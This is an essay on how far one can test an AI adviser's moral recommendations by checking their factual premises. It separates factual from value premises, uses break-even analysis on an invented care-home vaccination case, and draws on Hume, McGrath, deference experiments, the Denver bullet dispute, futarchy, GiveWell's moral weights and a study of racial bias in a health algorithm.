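# Checking the Factual Premises of Moral Recommendations Made by AI

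## Why anyone would check the facts behind an AI's moral advice

People and institutions now ask AI systems what they ought to do. Large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, readily give such moral recommendations. Most moral recommendations depend partly on factual premises, which are claims about what is, was or will be true, such as how many people a policy will save. They also depend on value premises, which are claims about what matters, how much it matters, or what nobody may do. Philosophers have long doubted that anyone can test whether a moral recommendation is correct. Factual premises look much easier to test, which raises the question of how much a tester could learn about a moral adviser by checking only those.

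In an invented case, a health authority asks an AI system whether to require vaccination for everyone who works in its care homes, and the system recommends the requirement. It predicts that the requirement will prevent 20 deaths among residents each year, but that 300 workers will resign and the resulting understaffing will cause 5 deaths. It then subtracts 10 lives for the pressure on 1,000 reluctant workers, counting that pressure as 0.01 of a life per worker. This leaves a net benefit of 5 lives.

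Suppose the authority's director doubts this advice. If 300 resignations seems too low, the director can find out what happened when other employers imposed a similar rule, or impose the rule and count the resignations. But counting won't settle whether putting pressure on a care worker is as bad as a hundredth of a death.

### From "is" to "ought"

In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), David Hume observed that the moral writers he read would first state what is the case, about God or human affairs, and then switch without warning to what ought to be the case. He thought that "ought" expressed a new relation, and that these writers should have explained how they derived it from claims that didn't contain it.

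In the care-home case, the prediction that the requirement will avert 20 deaths and cause 5 implies nothing about what the authority ought to do without a moral premise, such as "the authority ought to minimize deaths, while giving some weight to the pressure on workers". Someone who thinks that no employer may make a medical procedure a condition of work can accept every prediction and still reject the advice.

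Hume's gap helps explain why there is no agreed set of correct answers for checking moral verdicts, as there is for arithmetic. Data alone can't produce one, and people who share all the data still disagree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Epistemology* describes two people who agree that capital punishment has no general deterrent value but can still disagree about whether it is ever justified, because one of them thinks it fits certain crimes whatever its other consequences. The gap doesn't show that moral claims are never true, and many philosophers who accept it also believe in moral facts.

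Moral disagreement is easy to exaggerate. People everywhere seem to value benevolence, fairness and loyalty, and people of every culture agree that a passer-by should ruin a new suit to pull a drowning toddler out of a pond. Disagreements arise when widely shared values conflict and people rank them differently. In the care-home case, for example, the safety of residents conflicts with the freedom of workers to refuse.

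### The problem of finding a moral expert

In most fields, people who can't check an answer themselves can find an expert. Sarah McGrath, a philosopher at Princeton, has argued that this is much harder to do in ethics. Sherman (2014), in *Moral Disagreement and Epistemic Advantages*, draws two reasons from McGrath's 2008 paper *Moral Disagreement and Moral Expertise*. One is the lack of an "independent check", a way to test a supposed expert without judging the disputed question oneself. The other is that moral philosophers have examined these questions thoroughly and have not converged on answers. McGrath's *Skepticism about Moral Expertise as a Puzzle for Moral Realism* (2011) argues that if there are moral facts that are hard to discover, some people ought to be better placed than others to discover them, and deferring to those people should seem no odder than deferring to a geographer,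 yet it does seem odder.

In *Sarah McGrath*, an interview on Pierson and Gibert's bioethics podcast, McGrath used weather forecasting to explain why it is hard to check whether a moral adviser is reliable. If a phone app predicts rain within 30 minutes, its user can go outside and see, without knowing any meteorology or consulting a rival app. But two eminent philosophers, Peter Singer, who judges acts by their consequences, and Christine Korsgaard, who follows Kant, will give different answers to some hard moral questions. The only apparent way to tell which of them is more reliable is to work through the questions oneself.

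In 2007, Michael Cholbi named a closely related difficulty the credentials problem. People who can tell good moral advice from bad in a complex situation don't need a moral expert, while those who do need one can't recognize the expert, because they can't tell whether the advice is correct. Pierson and Gibert add that people with poor moral judgment will tend to pick out as experts those who share it, whereas someone with a terrible sense of direction can still find out who has a good one by seeing who reaches their destination.

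McGrath regards this as a difference of degree. For instance, social unrest is some evidence that a society is unjust, and someone who has repeatedly argued against a friend's moral views and then come to accept them has some reason to trust that friend next time. Other philosophers have looked for a way to check advisers by how life goes for the people who follow their advice. All of these checks are much harder than looking out of the window.

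Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist* describes two early studies that compared OpenAI models with Kwame Anthony Appiah, the philosopher who writes the newspaper's ethics column. In one, students, ethics experts and 100 people recruited online saw no significant difference in value between Appiah's advice and GPT-4's. In the other, 900 online evaluators rated advice from the later GPT-4o as more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected that a crowd worker reading quickly might well reject an answer Appiah had thought about for a long time, and might be wrong to do so. His objection seems right, because the studies had no answer key to show how the raters' approval related to correctness. The models are also long out of date, so the comparisons are now of historical interest.

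### Does trust need an independent check?

Sliwa (2012), in *In defense of moral testimony*, argues that the demand for an independent check is too strong. If people can't check a friend's moral judgment without relying on their own, they can't check their own independently either, so the missing check gives them no reason to prefer their own. The demand would also rule out kinds of trust that nobody objects to. People believe eyewitnesses, though they can't assess anyone's eyesight without at some point using their own senses. They also believe mathematicians, whose work they can assess only by doing mathematics or trusting someone else who does.

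On Sliwa's account, a person needs some reason to think that the adviser is reliable on the question at hand. People often have such reasons. For example, a couple planning a wedding might wonder whether it would be fair to ask the richer set of parents to pay more. A friend is probably a better judge than the couple, because the friend has no money at stake. The couple might also have reason to rely on an adviser who has judged similar matters well before, or who was recommended by someone they trust.

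This reply works against anyone who would tell people to rely on their own moral judgment whenever they can't test an adviser's. It is less useful to the director of the health authority, because compulsory vaccination is controversial, and Sliwa accepts that testimony is an unreliable guide on controversial questions, moral or otherwise. If experts disagree about whether a painting is a Monet, its owner can't settle the matter by picking one expert and believing them. Similarly, a different adviser might well have given the director the opposite answer. Even if trust doesn't generally require a check, one that the director could use without first taking a side would still be worth having.

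### Deferring to a moral view and deferring to the facts

*The Puzzle of Pure Moral Deference* (McGrath 2009) draws a distinction that shows where such a check might come from. Pure moral deference means adopting someone's moral view because you think their moral judgment is better, when you both already have the same information. McGrath's example is a man who has looked at the facts about factory farming and sees nothing wrong with eating meat, but is a vegetarian because his wife told him that eating meat is immoral. Most people find this peculiar, though they don't object when a student believes a history lecturer about which of the Nazis was the worst. The student also adopts a moral claim, but because the lecturer knows more about what each man did. McGrath calls this impure deference; "fact-based" is a plainer name.

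Philosophers still disagree about why pure deference seems odd. McGrath (2026), in *Skepticism about Pure Moral Deference*, holds that people who defer in this way can't do the right thing for the reasons that make it right, and defends this explanation with cases about artificial moral advisers. Timothy Williamson has attributed the unease to a parochial taste for autonomy. If McGrath is right, part of the objection would apply even to a perfectly accurate adviser. Fact-based deference seems to avoid that part, since a director who learns from the system how many residents the requirement would save can then act for their sake.

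The AI system in the care-home case gives a single verdict, and a director who accepts it defers in both ways. Accepting the figure of 300 resignations is fact-based deference. Accepting 0.01 of a life as the right weight for pressure on a worker is pure deference, or very close to it. The proposal under study is to separate the two, because the factual part of moral advice can be checked independently. People who disagree sharply about whether compulsory vaccination is right can still count the same resignation letters and get the same total.

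Facts have discredited moral views before. Sherman points out that widespread misinformation about race helped support slavery in the American South, and that people who now know it was false are better placed to judge slavery than its defenders were. McGrath also accepts that people today have this kind of advantage over slavery's past defenders. But Sherman also reports an argument by the philosopher David Killoren that many defenders had the same facts as their opponents and still found slavery acceptable. Correcting a factual premise can remove support for a moral view without changing the mind of anyone who holds it.

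### How people respond to moral advice from AI

Checking the facts behind an AI system's moral advice would matter less if users already weighed each reason it gave, because they might then catch the bad ones themselves. *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) reports three experiments in the United Kingdom on how people respond to such advice.

In the first study, 189 people read six everyday dilemmas. In one, someone has agreed to sell a laptop to an uncle for $200 and then learns that it would sell for $300 online. Each dilemma came with four sentences of advice, which favoured either the selfish or the altruistic option throughout. GPT-4o wrote all the advice, but half the participants believed the author was a human with a doctorate in philosophy. Participants then marked what should be done on a 100-point scale. Those who had read selfish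 advice answered about 13 points nearer the selfish end than those who had read altruistic advice. The supposed author made no significant difference to the answers, although participants rated the human as the more reliable adviser.

The second experiment tested the effect of past performance, one of the ordinary grounds for trust that Sliwa lists. Its 490 participants first gave their own view of a dilemma. They then asked a chatbot called AdviceAI two questions of their own and read its advice on a further problem. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to be useful to some participants and useless to others. The useless version suggested daily interpretive dance and three varieties of potted plant to a participant whose teammates weren't doing their share of the work. On a scale from −50 to 50, participants rated the quality of the useful version at 38 and the useless version at −33.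 All of them then read competent advice on the original dilemma, presented under AdviceAI's name, and answered the dilemma again.

The bad record made no detectable difference to how much the advice moved them. Selfish and altruistic advice pushed answers about 24 points apart with the useful chatbot and about 29 points apart with the useless one. A bad record would be expected to shrink that gap, not widen it, but a difference of this size could easily be chance.

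In their third experiment, Landes and colleagues gave 663 people only selfish advice and varied the reasons attached to it. Some participants saw the original reasons. Others saw no reasons, just the recommendation and a neutral restatement of the dilemma. The rest saw absurd reasons, such as that laptops become sentient and resent a low price. The recommendation without reasons moved answers about 7 points towards the selfish option, and adding the original reasons made it no more persuasive. The absurd reasons moved answers about 7 points the other way, which the researchers hadn't predicted and treat with caution. They conclude that people defer to each piece of advice if it "seems good enough". Krügel and colleagues (2026), using a dilemma about sacrificing one person to save others, also found that justifying a recommendation made it no more persuasive.

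The dilemmas have small stakes, and the last two experiments used only two of them. A health authority also has staff whose job is to read advice carefully. Landes and colleagues suspect people may defer more readily when the details are complex and the outcomes uncertain, as in medical ethics, but they didn't test that.

The experiments weren't designed to test factual premises, but the laptop advice contains one. Its reasons for selling online included a prediction that the uncle "will likely understand". Nothing in the dilemma supports this, and for many uncles it is presumably false. Participants who saw that prediction along with the other reasons shifted no further toward the advice than participants who saw no reasons. This suggests that few of them relied on the prediction, and people have little reason to check a claim they don't rely on. Participants did reject the claim about sentient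 laptops, which anyone can see is false. But a reader who rejects only absurd claims will accept a forecast of 300 resignations when the true number will be 900, because 300 doesn't look absurd.

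## Dividing a recommendation into factual and value premises

A director who can't tell whether 300 or 900 care workers will resign can still work out whether the advice would be wrong if 900 did. To do this, the director has to separate the system's premises from one another, usually by writing the recommendation as an argument or as a sum.

### Arguments and sums

Written as an argument, a recommendation has at least one value premise, at least one factual premise, and a conclusion that follows from them. The care-home advice comes out roughly like this:

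- *Value premise:* The authority ought to adopt a measure that saves more lives than it costs, counting the pressure on each reluctant worker as 0.01 of a life.
- *Factual premise:* Compulsory vaccination would prevent 20 deaths a year, cause 5 through understaffing, and put pressure on 1,000 reluctant workers.
- *Conclusion:* The authority ought to make vaccination compulsory.

Anyone who accepts both premises must accept the conclusion, so an opponent of the requirement must say which premise is false. Refuting a premise shows that the system's own reasons don't support its advice, but the conclusion could still be true, because there may be a better argument for it.

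To write the recommendation as a sum, list the possible outcomes of each option, multiply the probability of each outcome by its value, and add up the results:

score = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + … + pₙvₙ

Here p₁ is the probability that the option would bring about outcome 1, and v₁ is how good or bad that outcome is. The option with the highest score wins. The probabilities are factual premises and the values are value premises. The forecast of 20 prevented deaths may itself be a small sum of this kind, since an even chance of preventing 30 deaths or 10 comes to 20. If doing nothing scores 0, the requirement scores

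20 − 5 − (1,000 × 0.01) = +5

and the system recommends it.

The sum depends on value premises that don't appear as numbers. One is that an even chance of 30 or 10 is exactly as good as a certain 20. Another is that enough small burdens on workers add up to something as bad as a death, which some people would flatly deny. Writing the advice as an argument makes these premises easier to notice, because someone has to state them.

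Factual premises can also be wrong even when each number looks plausible. *The Methodology of Positive Policy Analysis* (Robert and Zeckhauser, 2010) sorts factual disagreements into scope (which part of the world the analysis covers), model (how that part works) and estimate (how large the quantities are). The figure of 300 resignations is an estimate. The system's figures also imply a model in which every 60 resignations cause one death. This model is doubtful, because a care home might cope with a few vacancies and then fail badly after a few more. Leaving out the hospitals that might hire the departing workers is a choice of scope.

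Robert and Zeckhauser divide value disagreements similarly into standing (who counts), criteria (what counts) and weights (how much). A change in any of these can reverse a policy while the science stays the same. During the first Trump administration, the US Environmental Protection Agency repealed the Clean Power Plan, an Obama-era climate rule, and proposed a much weaker one. According to The Regulatory Review's *To End Science Denial, Admit That Policymaking Is Not All Science* (2021), the agency rejected the weight that the plan gave to future generations and foreign countries, not the climate science behind it. Someone who checked only the climate science would have missed the reason for the change.

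### How wrong a premise can be before the verdict changes

If 900 workers resign instead of 300, the system's model predicts 15 deaths from understaffing instead of 5. The score becomes 20 − 15 − 10 = −5, and the system should recommend against the requirement. If the forecast stays at 300 resignations but the weight on pressure doubles to 0.02 of a life per worker, the score is 20 − 5 − 20, which is also −5. So two directors could oppose the requirement equally strongly for unrelated reasons. Good evidence that only 300 workers will resign would persuade the director who expects 900, but not the one who thinks pressure matters twice as much.

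The break-even point of a premise is the value at which the score reaches zero if the other premises stay fixed. For the number of resignations, r, the equation is 20 − r/60 − 10 = 0, so r = 600. For the weight on pressure, w, it is 20 − 5 − 1,000w = 0, so w = 0.015.

| Premise | Kind | System's figure | Break-even point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths prevented by vaccination | factual | 20 | 15 |
| Workers who resign | factual | 300 | 600 |
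| Resignations per death from understaffing | factual | 60 | 30 |
| Reluctant workers under pressure | factual | 1,000 | 1,500 |
| Weight of pressure on one worker | value | 0.01 | 0.015 |

A decisive premise is one whose falsity would change the recommendation. If the recommendation would change only once 600 workers resigned, the decisive premise is that fewer than 600 will resign. "Exactly 300 workers will resign" isn't decisive, because the recommendation would be the same if 310 resigned. The decisive premise is also easier to check, since a director who can't predict the exact number may still be able to rule out 600 or more.

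Break-even points can mislead when several premises are wrong at once. With 500 resignations and a weight of 0.013, neither premise has reached its own break-even point, but the score is 20 − 8.3 − 13 = −1.3. A director who checked each premise only against its own break-even point would accept bad advice.

Which premise to check first depends on how uncertain each one is, as well as how much room for error it has. The forecast of 20 prevented deaths has the least room in proportion to its size, since a fall of a quarter would bring the score to zero. But if good studies already put that number between 18 and 22, there is little point in studying it further. The number of resignations has more room but may be far less certain. Suppose the director thinks there is a 70% chance that 300 workers will resign and a 30% chance that 900 will. Imposing the requirement then has an expected score of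 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × (−5) = 2, so without further information the director should impose it. A director who could learn the true number first would impose the requirement only if the number was 300, for an expected score of 0.7 × 5 = 3.5. Finding out is therefore worth up to 1.5 lives a year, which the director can compare with the cost of a survey or a trial. By the same calculation, there is no value in checking a premise that has no real chance of crossing its break-even point.

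No survey can settle how much weight to give the pressure on workers, but a break-even point also helps here because the director doesn't have to say exactly how bad the pressure is. The director only has to decide whether pressing about 67 workers to accept a vaccine is worse than letting one resident die.

### Stating a factual premise so that it could turn out false

Much moral advice comes without numbers. The laptop advice in the experiments by Landes and colleagues included the prediction that the uncle "will likely understand", which wouldn't strictly be proven false if he were furious.

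The sociologist Allan Mazur met the same problem in the 1970s, when he tried to referee a dispute between experts over very high-voltage power lines in New York State. He describes the attempt in *Separating Disputes over Facts from Disputes over Values*, written with Marino and Becker, the lines' main scientific critics. Their first list of factual claims stated that electromagnetic fields from the lines were likely to cause "biological effects", and that nobody could show that such effects were harmless. Experts on the other side objected that these claims were too vague to test.

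Marino and Becker then rewrote the list. The new version predicted that people exposed for as little as five years to the field of a 765-kilovolt line would differ from unexposed people in growth, stress, behaviour and the working of the heart and nervous system. It named measurements for each, such as height, blood pressure and reaction time. Two of the opposing experts now found the claims specific enough to judge and disagreed with them, though another still thought them almost impossible to judge. The exchange also removed one dispute. Marino and Becker had believed that one opponent thought biological effects were impossible, but he told Mazur he had never held that view.

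Mazur argues that a referee needs to remove only the blatant value statements, because values that all sides share cause no trouble in practice. This is a reply to the common objection that nobody can cleanly separate facts from values. The experts who defended the lines refused to go on to a public debate, partly because they feared it would lend their opponents credibility. An AI system should be easier to referee, since it has no reputation to protect and a user can ask it to replace "likely" with a probability.

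### Factual premises about duties and rights

The sum suits people who judge acts by their consequences. Those who think in terms of duties and rights may refuse to add anything up, but their verdicts usually depend on factual premises too.

Suppose an AI system says that a surgeon wronged a patient by operating without informed consent. The value premise is that it is wrong for surgeons to operate without such consent. Whether the patient knew that the operation could leave her infertile is a factual question, which a recording of the consultation might answer. The system might also tell a woman to lend her brother money because she promised to. If her old messages show that she only promised to think about it, that reason for the loan is mistaken. Or it might tell a company to drop a hiring test because the test treats older applicants worse. The company can check this by comparing how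 older and younger applicants with the same qualifications have fared.

These premises mostly concern the past or present, so a tester doesn't have to wait to see whether a forecast comes true. They also tend to be all or nothing. The woman either made the promise or didn't, with no threshold like the 600th resignation. Degree does matter to someone who thinks a right gives way when enough is at stake. A director might hold that an authority may compel vaccination only if doing so saves at least 50 lives a year. The forecast in the care-home case is a net 15, so the true figure would have to be more than three times as high to change this director's position.

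A duty or right can also make a fact decisive even if the system's sum leaves it out. Some opponents of the requirement may believe that employers have no right to impose a medical procedure on workers who never agreed to it. Their objection fails if every worker's contract already contains a vaccination clause, however many people resign. A director who checked only the numbers in the sum would not look at the contracts.

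### Verdicts with nothing to test

Other opponents may hold that no employer may make a medical procedure a condition of work, whatever the contract says. Their verdict still rests on the factual premises that vaccination is a medical procedure and that workers who refuse it will lose their jobs, but nobody disputes those, so a tester has nothing useful to check. Similarly, the power-line dispute involved not only the health scare but also objections to the utilities' use of eminent domain, the legal power to force a landowner to sell. A farmer who saw this as a violation of property rights could have kept objecting even if a perfect study had shown the lines to be harmless.

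Suppose a son promises his dying father that he will never sell the family farm. Nobody else knows about the promise, and selling would make the whole family better off. People can accept all of these facts and still disagree about whether he may sell.

Philosophers and psychologists deliberately stipulate the facts in many of the dilemmas they use. For example, they usually stipulate that sacrificing one person will save five others. An adviser can't get that fact wrong, so its answers provide no evidence about how well it predicts outcomes.

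Some people's verdicts also don't depend on particular numbers. GiveWell, a US nonprofit that directs donations to cost-effective charities, commissioned the research organisation IDinsight to ask people living in poverty in Ghana and Kenya to choose between saving lives and giving out cash. IDinsight's *Advancing the measurement of beneficiary preferences through updated methods* reports that a substantial share always chose to save another life, even when the alternative was cash for an extremely large number of people. No estimate of how many people would get cash could change these respondents' choice, though they would presumably still care whether the life-saving programme really saved lives. The researchers also worried that people might choose differently if the choice were real.

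A tester can usually tell whether a disagreement over a recommendation is about values by asking what finding would change the recommendation. If it would change only if facts that everyone already accepts turned out to be false, the tester should report that the disagreement is about values.

### Police bullets in Denver

In the 1970s the psychologists Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman helped the city of Denver settle a dispute by getting the factual premises from one group of people and the value premises from another. They described the exercise in *Science* in 1976, and *The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making* (Dawes, 1979) quotes their account at length.

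In 1974 the Denver police wanted to replace their round-nosed bullets because, they said, people shot with them were too often able to fire back. The police chief recommended a hollow-point bullet, which supposedly flattens on impact. The American Civil Liberties Union, minority groups and others replied that hollow-points were outlawed "dum-dum" bullets and caused far worse injuries. The proposed *Ordinance to Prohibit the use of hollow-pointed ammunition by Denver Police* (1974) would have banned them. Both sides called on ballistics experts and argued for or against particular bullets, so policymakers were in effect giving opinions on ballistics, and ballistics experts were giving opinions on social policy.

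Hammond and Adelman began by finding out from the policymakers what mattered about a bullet. Three things did:

- its stopping effectiveness, meaning the probability that someone hit in the torso couldn't return fire
- the probability that it would cause serious injury
- the probability that it would harm bystanders

The ballistics experts then rated the available bullets on each of the three considerations. The last step was to combine the ratings using weights that reflected how much each consideration mattered. The policymakers couldn't agree on the weights, so Hammond and Adelman suggested weighting all three equally.

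The bullet selected with this procedure stopped people more effectively than the one the police were using and was less likely to injure them seriously or threaten bystanders. It was also less likely to cause injury than the chief's hollow-point. The city council and the other parties accepted it, and the police adopted it.

According to the experts' ratings, a bullet could stop people better without injuring them worse. Stopping effectiveness depended largely on the width of the entry wound, while serious injury and danger to bystanders depended on how deeply the bullet penetrated. This part of the dispute turned out to be factual, because the new bullet was better than the old one in all three respects, so everyone who cared about those three things had reason to prefer it, whatever weight they gave to each.

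The weights did matter for choosing among the best bullets. Dawes notes that only eight were on the Pareto frontier, meaning that no other bullet was at least as good on both stopping effectiveness and harm and better on one of them. Any sensible weights would have selected one of these eight. Equal weights weren't neutral, either. The ratings for serious injury and harm to bystanders almost coincided, so giving each criterion a third of the total made avoiding harm count about twice as much as stopping effectiveness, and a police officer might reasonably have objected to that.

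Exact weights often matter less than people expect. Dawes compares the scores X + 2Y and 2X + Y, where X and Y are unrelated measurements. The scores have a correlation of 0.80, so they rank most options similarly. Weights matter more when options that do well on one measurement tend to do badly on the other. For example, a stricter vaccination rule that saves more residents would probably also put more pressure on workers.

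Hammond and two colleagues later argued, in *Making Better Use of Scientific Knowledge*, that failing to separate fact from value wastes knowledge and causes unnecessary disputes. One success in Denver doesn't show how often this happens, but the procedure would be easy to repeat with an AI system instead of experts. The health authority's board could choose the weight for pressure on workers, the system could forecast deaths and resignations, and the director could do the arithmetic. The authority would then defer to the system only about facts.

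### Voting on values and betting on beliefs

The economist Robin Hanson has proposed a form of government, which he calls futarchy, based on a similar division of labour. In *Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?*, he suggests that voters and their representatives define an official measure of national welfare, and that betting markets determine which policies would raise it.

Each proposed policy would have two markets for an asset whose eventual value depends on measured welfare. Trades in one market stand only if the government adopts the policy, and trades in the other stand only if the government rejects it. If the price is clearly higher in the adoption market, the policy becomes law, and the organisers cancel the trades in the other market and return the money. Traders profit by forecasting well, so they have a reason to be accurate even about policies they dislike.

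Suppose voters in the care-home case adopt a measure that counts each resident's death as 1 and each worker under pressure as 0.01, so lower scores are better. Market prices imply 200 deaths next year without the requirement and 185 with it. Pressure on 1,000 workers adds 10 to the requirement's score, for a total of 195, so it passes because 195 is below 200. If voters had set the weight at 0.02, the total would have been 205 and the requirement would have failed, even with the same forecasts from traders.

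Futarchy has the same weaknesses as the sum. If the official measure leaves out animals or future generations, policies that harm them will still pass whenever the measured benefits are large enough. Someone who thinks that certain things may never be done to people would need a veto outside the market, since no finite weight can represent that view. The market's factual predictions can also be unreliable, because few people may bother to trade on an obscure policy, and because a conditional price can differ from the policy's actual effect if the decision to adopt it reveals information. Hanson also describes a milder version in which the markets only advise policymakers. An AI system with a good prediction record could fill the same role.

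### GiveWell's moral weights

GiveWell already makes large decisions this way. GiveWell (2026) reports directing $427 million to charitable programmes in 2025 and expects its 2026 grants to approach or exceed $1 billion. To compare programmes, its researchers estimate what each would achieve and multiply the results by "moral weights", which GiveWell publishes and explains separately.

GiveWell (2025) measures benefits in units equal to the value of doubling one person's consumption for a year. On this scale, preventing a newborn's death counts as 84, a five-year-old's as 134 and a forty-year-old's as 86. Preventing the loss of a year of healthy life to disability counts as 2.3.

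GiveWell illustrates the method with two simplified grants. One prevents 100 deaths from malaria among children with an average age of one. GiveWell assigns 127 units to each death prevented, for a total of 12,700. The other grant cures 100 children of clubfoot in both feet. GiveWell rates the severity of the condition at 0.237 on a scale from 0 (full health) to 1 (death), assumes the benefit lasts 50 years, and values a year without disability at 2.3 units, so the total is 100 × 0.237 × 50 × 2.3, or about 2,725. If the grants cost the same, the malaria grant is much better. It would still be better if it prevented only 22 deaths, or if GiveWell valued a year without disability at 10 units, so an error in either premise alone would have to be large to change the result.

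The weights have changed since early 2019, when they came mainly from the personal values of GiveWell's staff. At that time, a child's death counted as 48 and an adult's as 85. IDinsight then surveyed 1,820 people on low incomes in Ghana and Kenya for GiveWell, and its *Measuring people's preferences as a case study in shifting power* reports that they consistently preferred saving children under five. GiveWell then set both weights at 100, and in 2020 it used a survey of about 70 of its largest donors to vary them by age.

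Whether such changes matter depends on the decision being made. GiveWell's initial analysis (2017) suggested that replacing its staff's weights with more standard ones wouldn't alter its overall view of how its top charities compared. In its explanation of the 2020 weights, GiveWell calculated that they made three of its health charities look 4% to 13% more cost-effective relative to GiveDirectly, which gives cash to poor households. But GiveWell also says that doubling the value it assigns to consumption could lift some income-raising programmes above its funding threshold, in which case it would expect to fund more of them and fewer life-saving programmes.

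GiveWell calls its current approach to moral weights unsatisfactory and ad hoc, and it commissioned further studies from IDinsight in 2025. These may give a better picture of what people in poor countries prefer, which is a factual question. Any claim about whether, or how closely, a charity ought to follow those preferences is a value premise. GiveWell has also compared some of its past forecasts with what its grants achieved. Such a comparison can show that a programme prevented fewer deaths than GiveWell expected, but it cannot show that a five-year-old's life should have counted as 120 instead of 134.

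## Claims that mix fact and value

The Denver procedure, GiveWell's moral weights and Hanson's futarchy all assume that people can state the facts without relying on the values. The economist Tyler Cowen doubted this in *Where do I disagree with Robin Hanson?* (Marginal Revolution, 2007). He predicted that futarchy would succeed only very partially, partly because he didn't think values and beliefs "can be so easily separated". Hanson replied on his blog, Overcoming Bias, that he had never called the separation easy.

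Cowen's post gives no example of a supposedly factual claim that contains a value, but philosophers of science have given many. The care-home forecast is a hard test for their arguments because it looks plainly factual. Suppose the authority employs 10,000 care workers, so the system reports the 300 resignations it expects as "3% will resign".

### Words that describe and judge at once

Calling an employer exploitative both describes and condemns how it treats its workers. Philosophers, following Bernard Williams, call such concepts "thick". Thin concepts such as "good" and "right" evaluate an act but barely describe it. Hilary Putnam used thick concepts to argue against a sharp line between fact and value. A historian who writes that a ruler's cruelty provoked rebellions is making a causal claim and also condemning the ruler. Defenders of Putnam's view add that nobody could learn to apply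 the word to new cases without understanding what people find bad about cruelty, and that the description therefore can't be separated from the evaluation.

The usual reply is that a good definition separates the fact from the value. In *Fact and Value*, Dupré tests this on the word "violent". A psychologist could define a violent child as one who commits more than five acts of aggression an hour. "Sam is violent" would then report a count, and Sam's parents could decide whether the count was bad. Dupré objects that people want such a count only because they already care about violence, and that a technical term is useful only if it captures what worried them. A definition can also carry a moral view. Dupré notes that, by definition, a man once couldn't rape his wife, because people assumed that a wife had no rights against her husband. A crime survey that used this definition would have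 left out every rape of a wife by her husband, however carefully the researchers counted.

This explains why people choose one definition over another, but people with different values can still use the same definition. Someone who thinks aggression is healthy in small boys can count Sam's outbursts and reach the same total as someone who is appalled by them. A reader who knows how the crime survey defined rape can see what it leaves out.

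The word "resign" is nearly neutral, but a system could describe the same 300 people in more judgmental terms, reporting that the requirement will "force out" 3% of workers or that 3% will "abandon their residents". The director can ask what observable event the word refers to, such as a worker leaving the payroll within six months.

"Pressure" needs a more careful definition, because the care-home sum multiplies the number of workers under pressure by a weight. Suppose the board chose that weight while picturing workers who would lose their homes without the job, but the system counted everyone who would rather not have the injection. Even if the count were accurate, the sum would be wrong, because the weight was chosen for a different definition of pressure.

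### Claims about well-being

A system might also tell the director that the requirement will lower the workers' well-being. Alexandrova, in *Can the science of well-being be objective?* (2018), calls this kind of statement a mixed claim, meaning an empirical claim about a cause or correlation in which the definition of at least one term presupposes a value judgment. One of her examples is the finding that people with long commutes have lower well-being.

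Psychologists measure well-being in three main ways. Some record how far people's positive emotions outweigh their negative ones during the day. Others ask people how satisfied they are with their lives overall. A third group asks about several aspects of a flourishing life, such as competence, relationships and meaning. Anyone who picks one of these measures, or inherits it from the founders of a research programme, takes a view on what makes a life go well.

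The choice of measure can decide whether the claim is true. An exhausted care worker who leaves her job rather than accept the vaccine may feel calmer from day to day. She may also judge that her life is going worse because she has lost her income, and she may miss being good at something. Her well-being would then have risen on the first measure and fallen on the other two, even if everyone agrees on the facts about her.

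Alexandrova traces the best reply to the philosopher Ernest Nagel, who distinguished appraising from estimating. Appraising means endorsing an ideal and judging whether something meets it, while estimating only means saying how far something has the ideal's features, which doesn't require endorsing the ideal. On this view, the system should drop the word "well-being" and report, for example, that average life satisfaction will fall by 0.2 points on a ten-point scale. People who think life satisfaction is a poor guide to well-being can still check that prediction.

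Alexandrova rejects Nagel's advice to purge science of mixed claims. In *Can the science of well-being be value free?*, she describes scientists who say it isn't their job to work out what well-being is, and calls this attitude a big mistake. But she warns that researchers who make mixed claims may overlook the values in their measures, and may impose those values on people who have reason to reject them. She proposes that researchers bring these values into the open, check whether they survive disagreement, and consult the people concerned. An adviser that publishes its definition has at least brought its values into the open.

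The director can then ask for a forecast on each measure. If workers do worse on all three, the director doesn't need to settle what well-being really is to make this decision. If the measures disagree, the recommendation depends on an unstated value premise. GiveWell's severity rating for clubfoot should be examined in the same way, because how bad it is to live with a condition is partly a question of value, even though the rating looks like a medical fact.

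"3% will resign" is a factual claim if it means that 3% will leave the payroll. It mixes fact and value if the director wants to know how many will leave involuntarily, because whether someone who had to choose between a vaccine and a job left voluntarily is partly a moral question. Someone has to define "involuntarily" before anyone can count those departures.

### Accurate forecasts of the wrong quantity

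A system can also mislead by accurately predicting a well-defined quantity, if that quantity is the wrong one. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines a commercial algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. By industry estimates, tools of this type scored roughly 200 million people a year. The extra help was for patients with complex health needs, but the developers had trained the algorithm to predict how much each patient would cost in the following year.

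The algorithm predicted costs well for both Black and White patients. Among patients with scores in the top 5%, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and White patients $34,059. But at the score that triggered automatic enrolment, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. The algorithm didn't use race as an input. The gap arose because Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, so an accurate forecast of cost had to understate how ill Black patients were. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several likely reasons for the lower spending, including barriers to getting care, discrimination and distrust of the health system.

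To measure the effect, the researchers simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier White patients just above the enrolment score with sicker Black patients just below it, until the two groups were equally ill. This raised the share of Black patients among those automatically enrolled from 17.7% to 46.5%.

To correct the bias, the researchers trained new algorithms on the same kind of data and changed only the target. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the target was cost and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. The manufacturer confirmed the bias in its own records of 3.7 million patients. It then worked with the researchers on a target that combined health with cost, which reduced the excess illness among Black patients at a given score by 84%.

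The developers couldn't choose what to predict from statistics alone, because the choice depends on a value premise. Predicting cost makes sense for someone who mainly wants to reduce spending, which the researchers accept was a reasonable aim, but someone who wants to help the sickest patients should predict illness. A tester who scored only the cost forecasts would have passed the algorithm without noticing the value premise.

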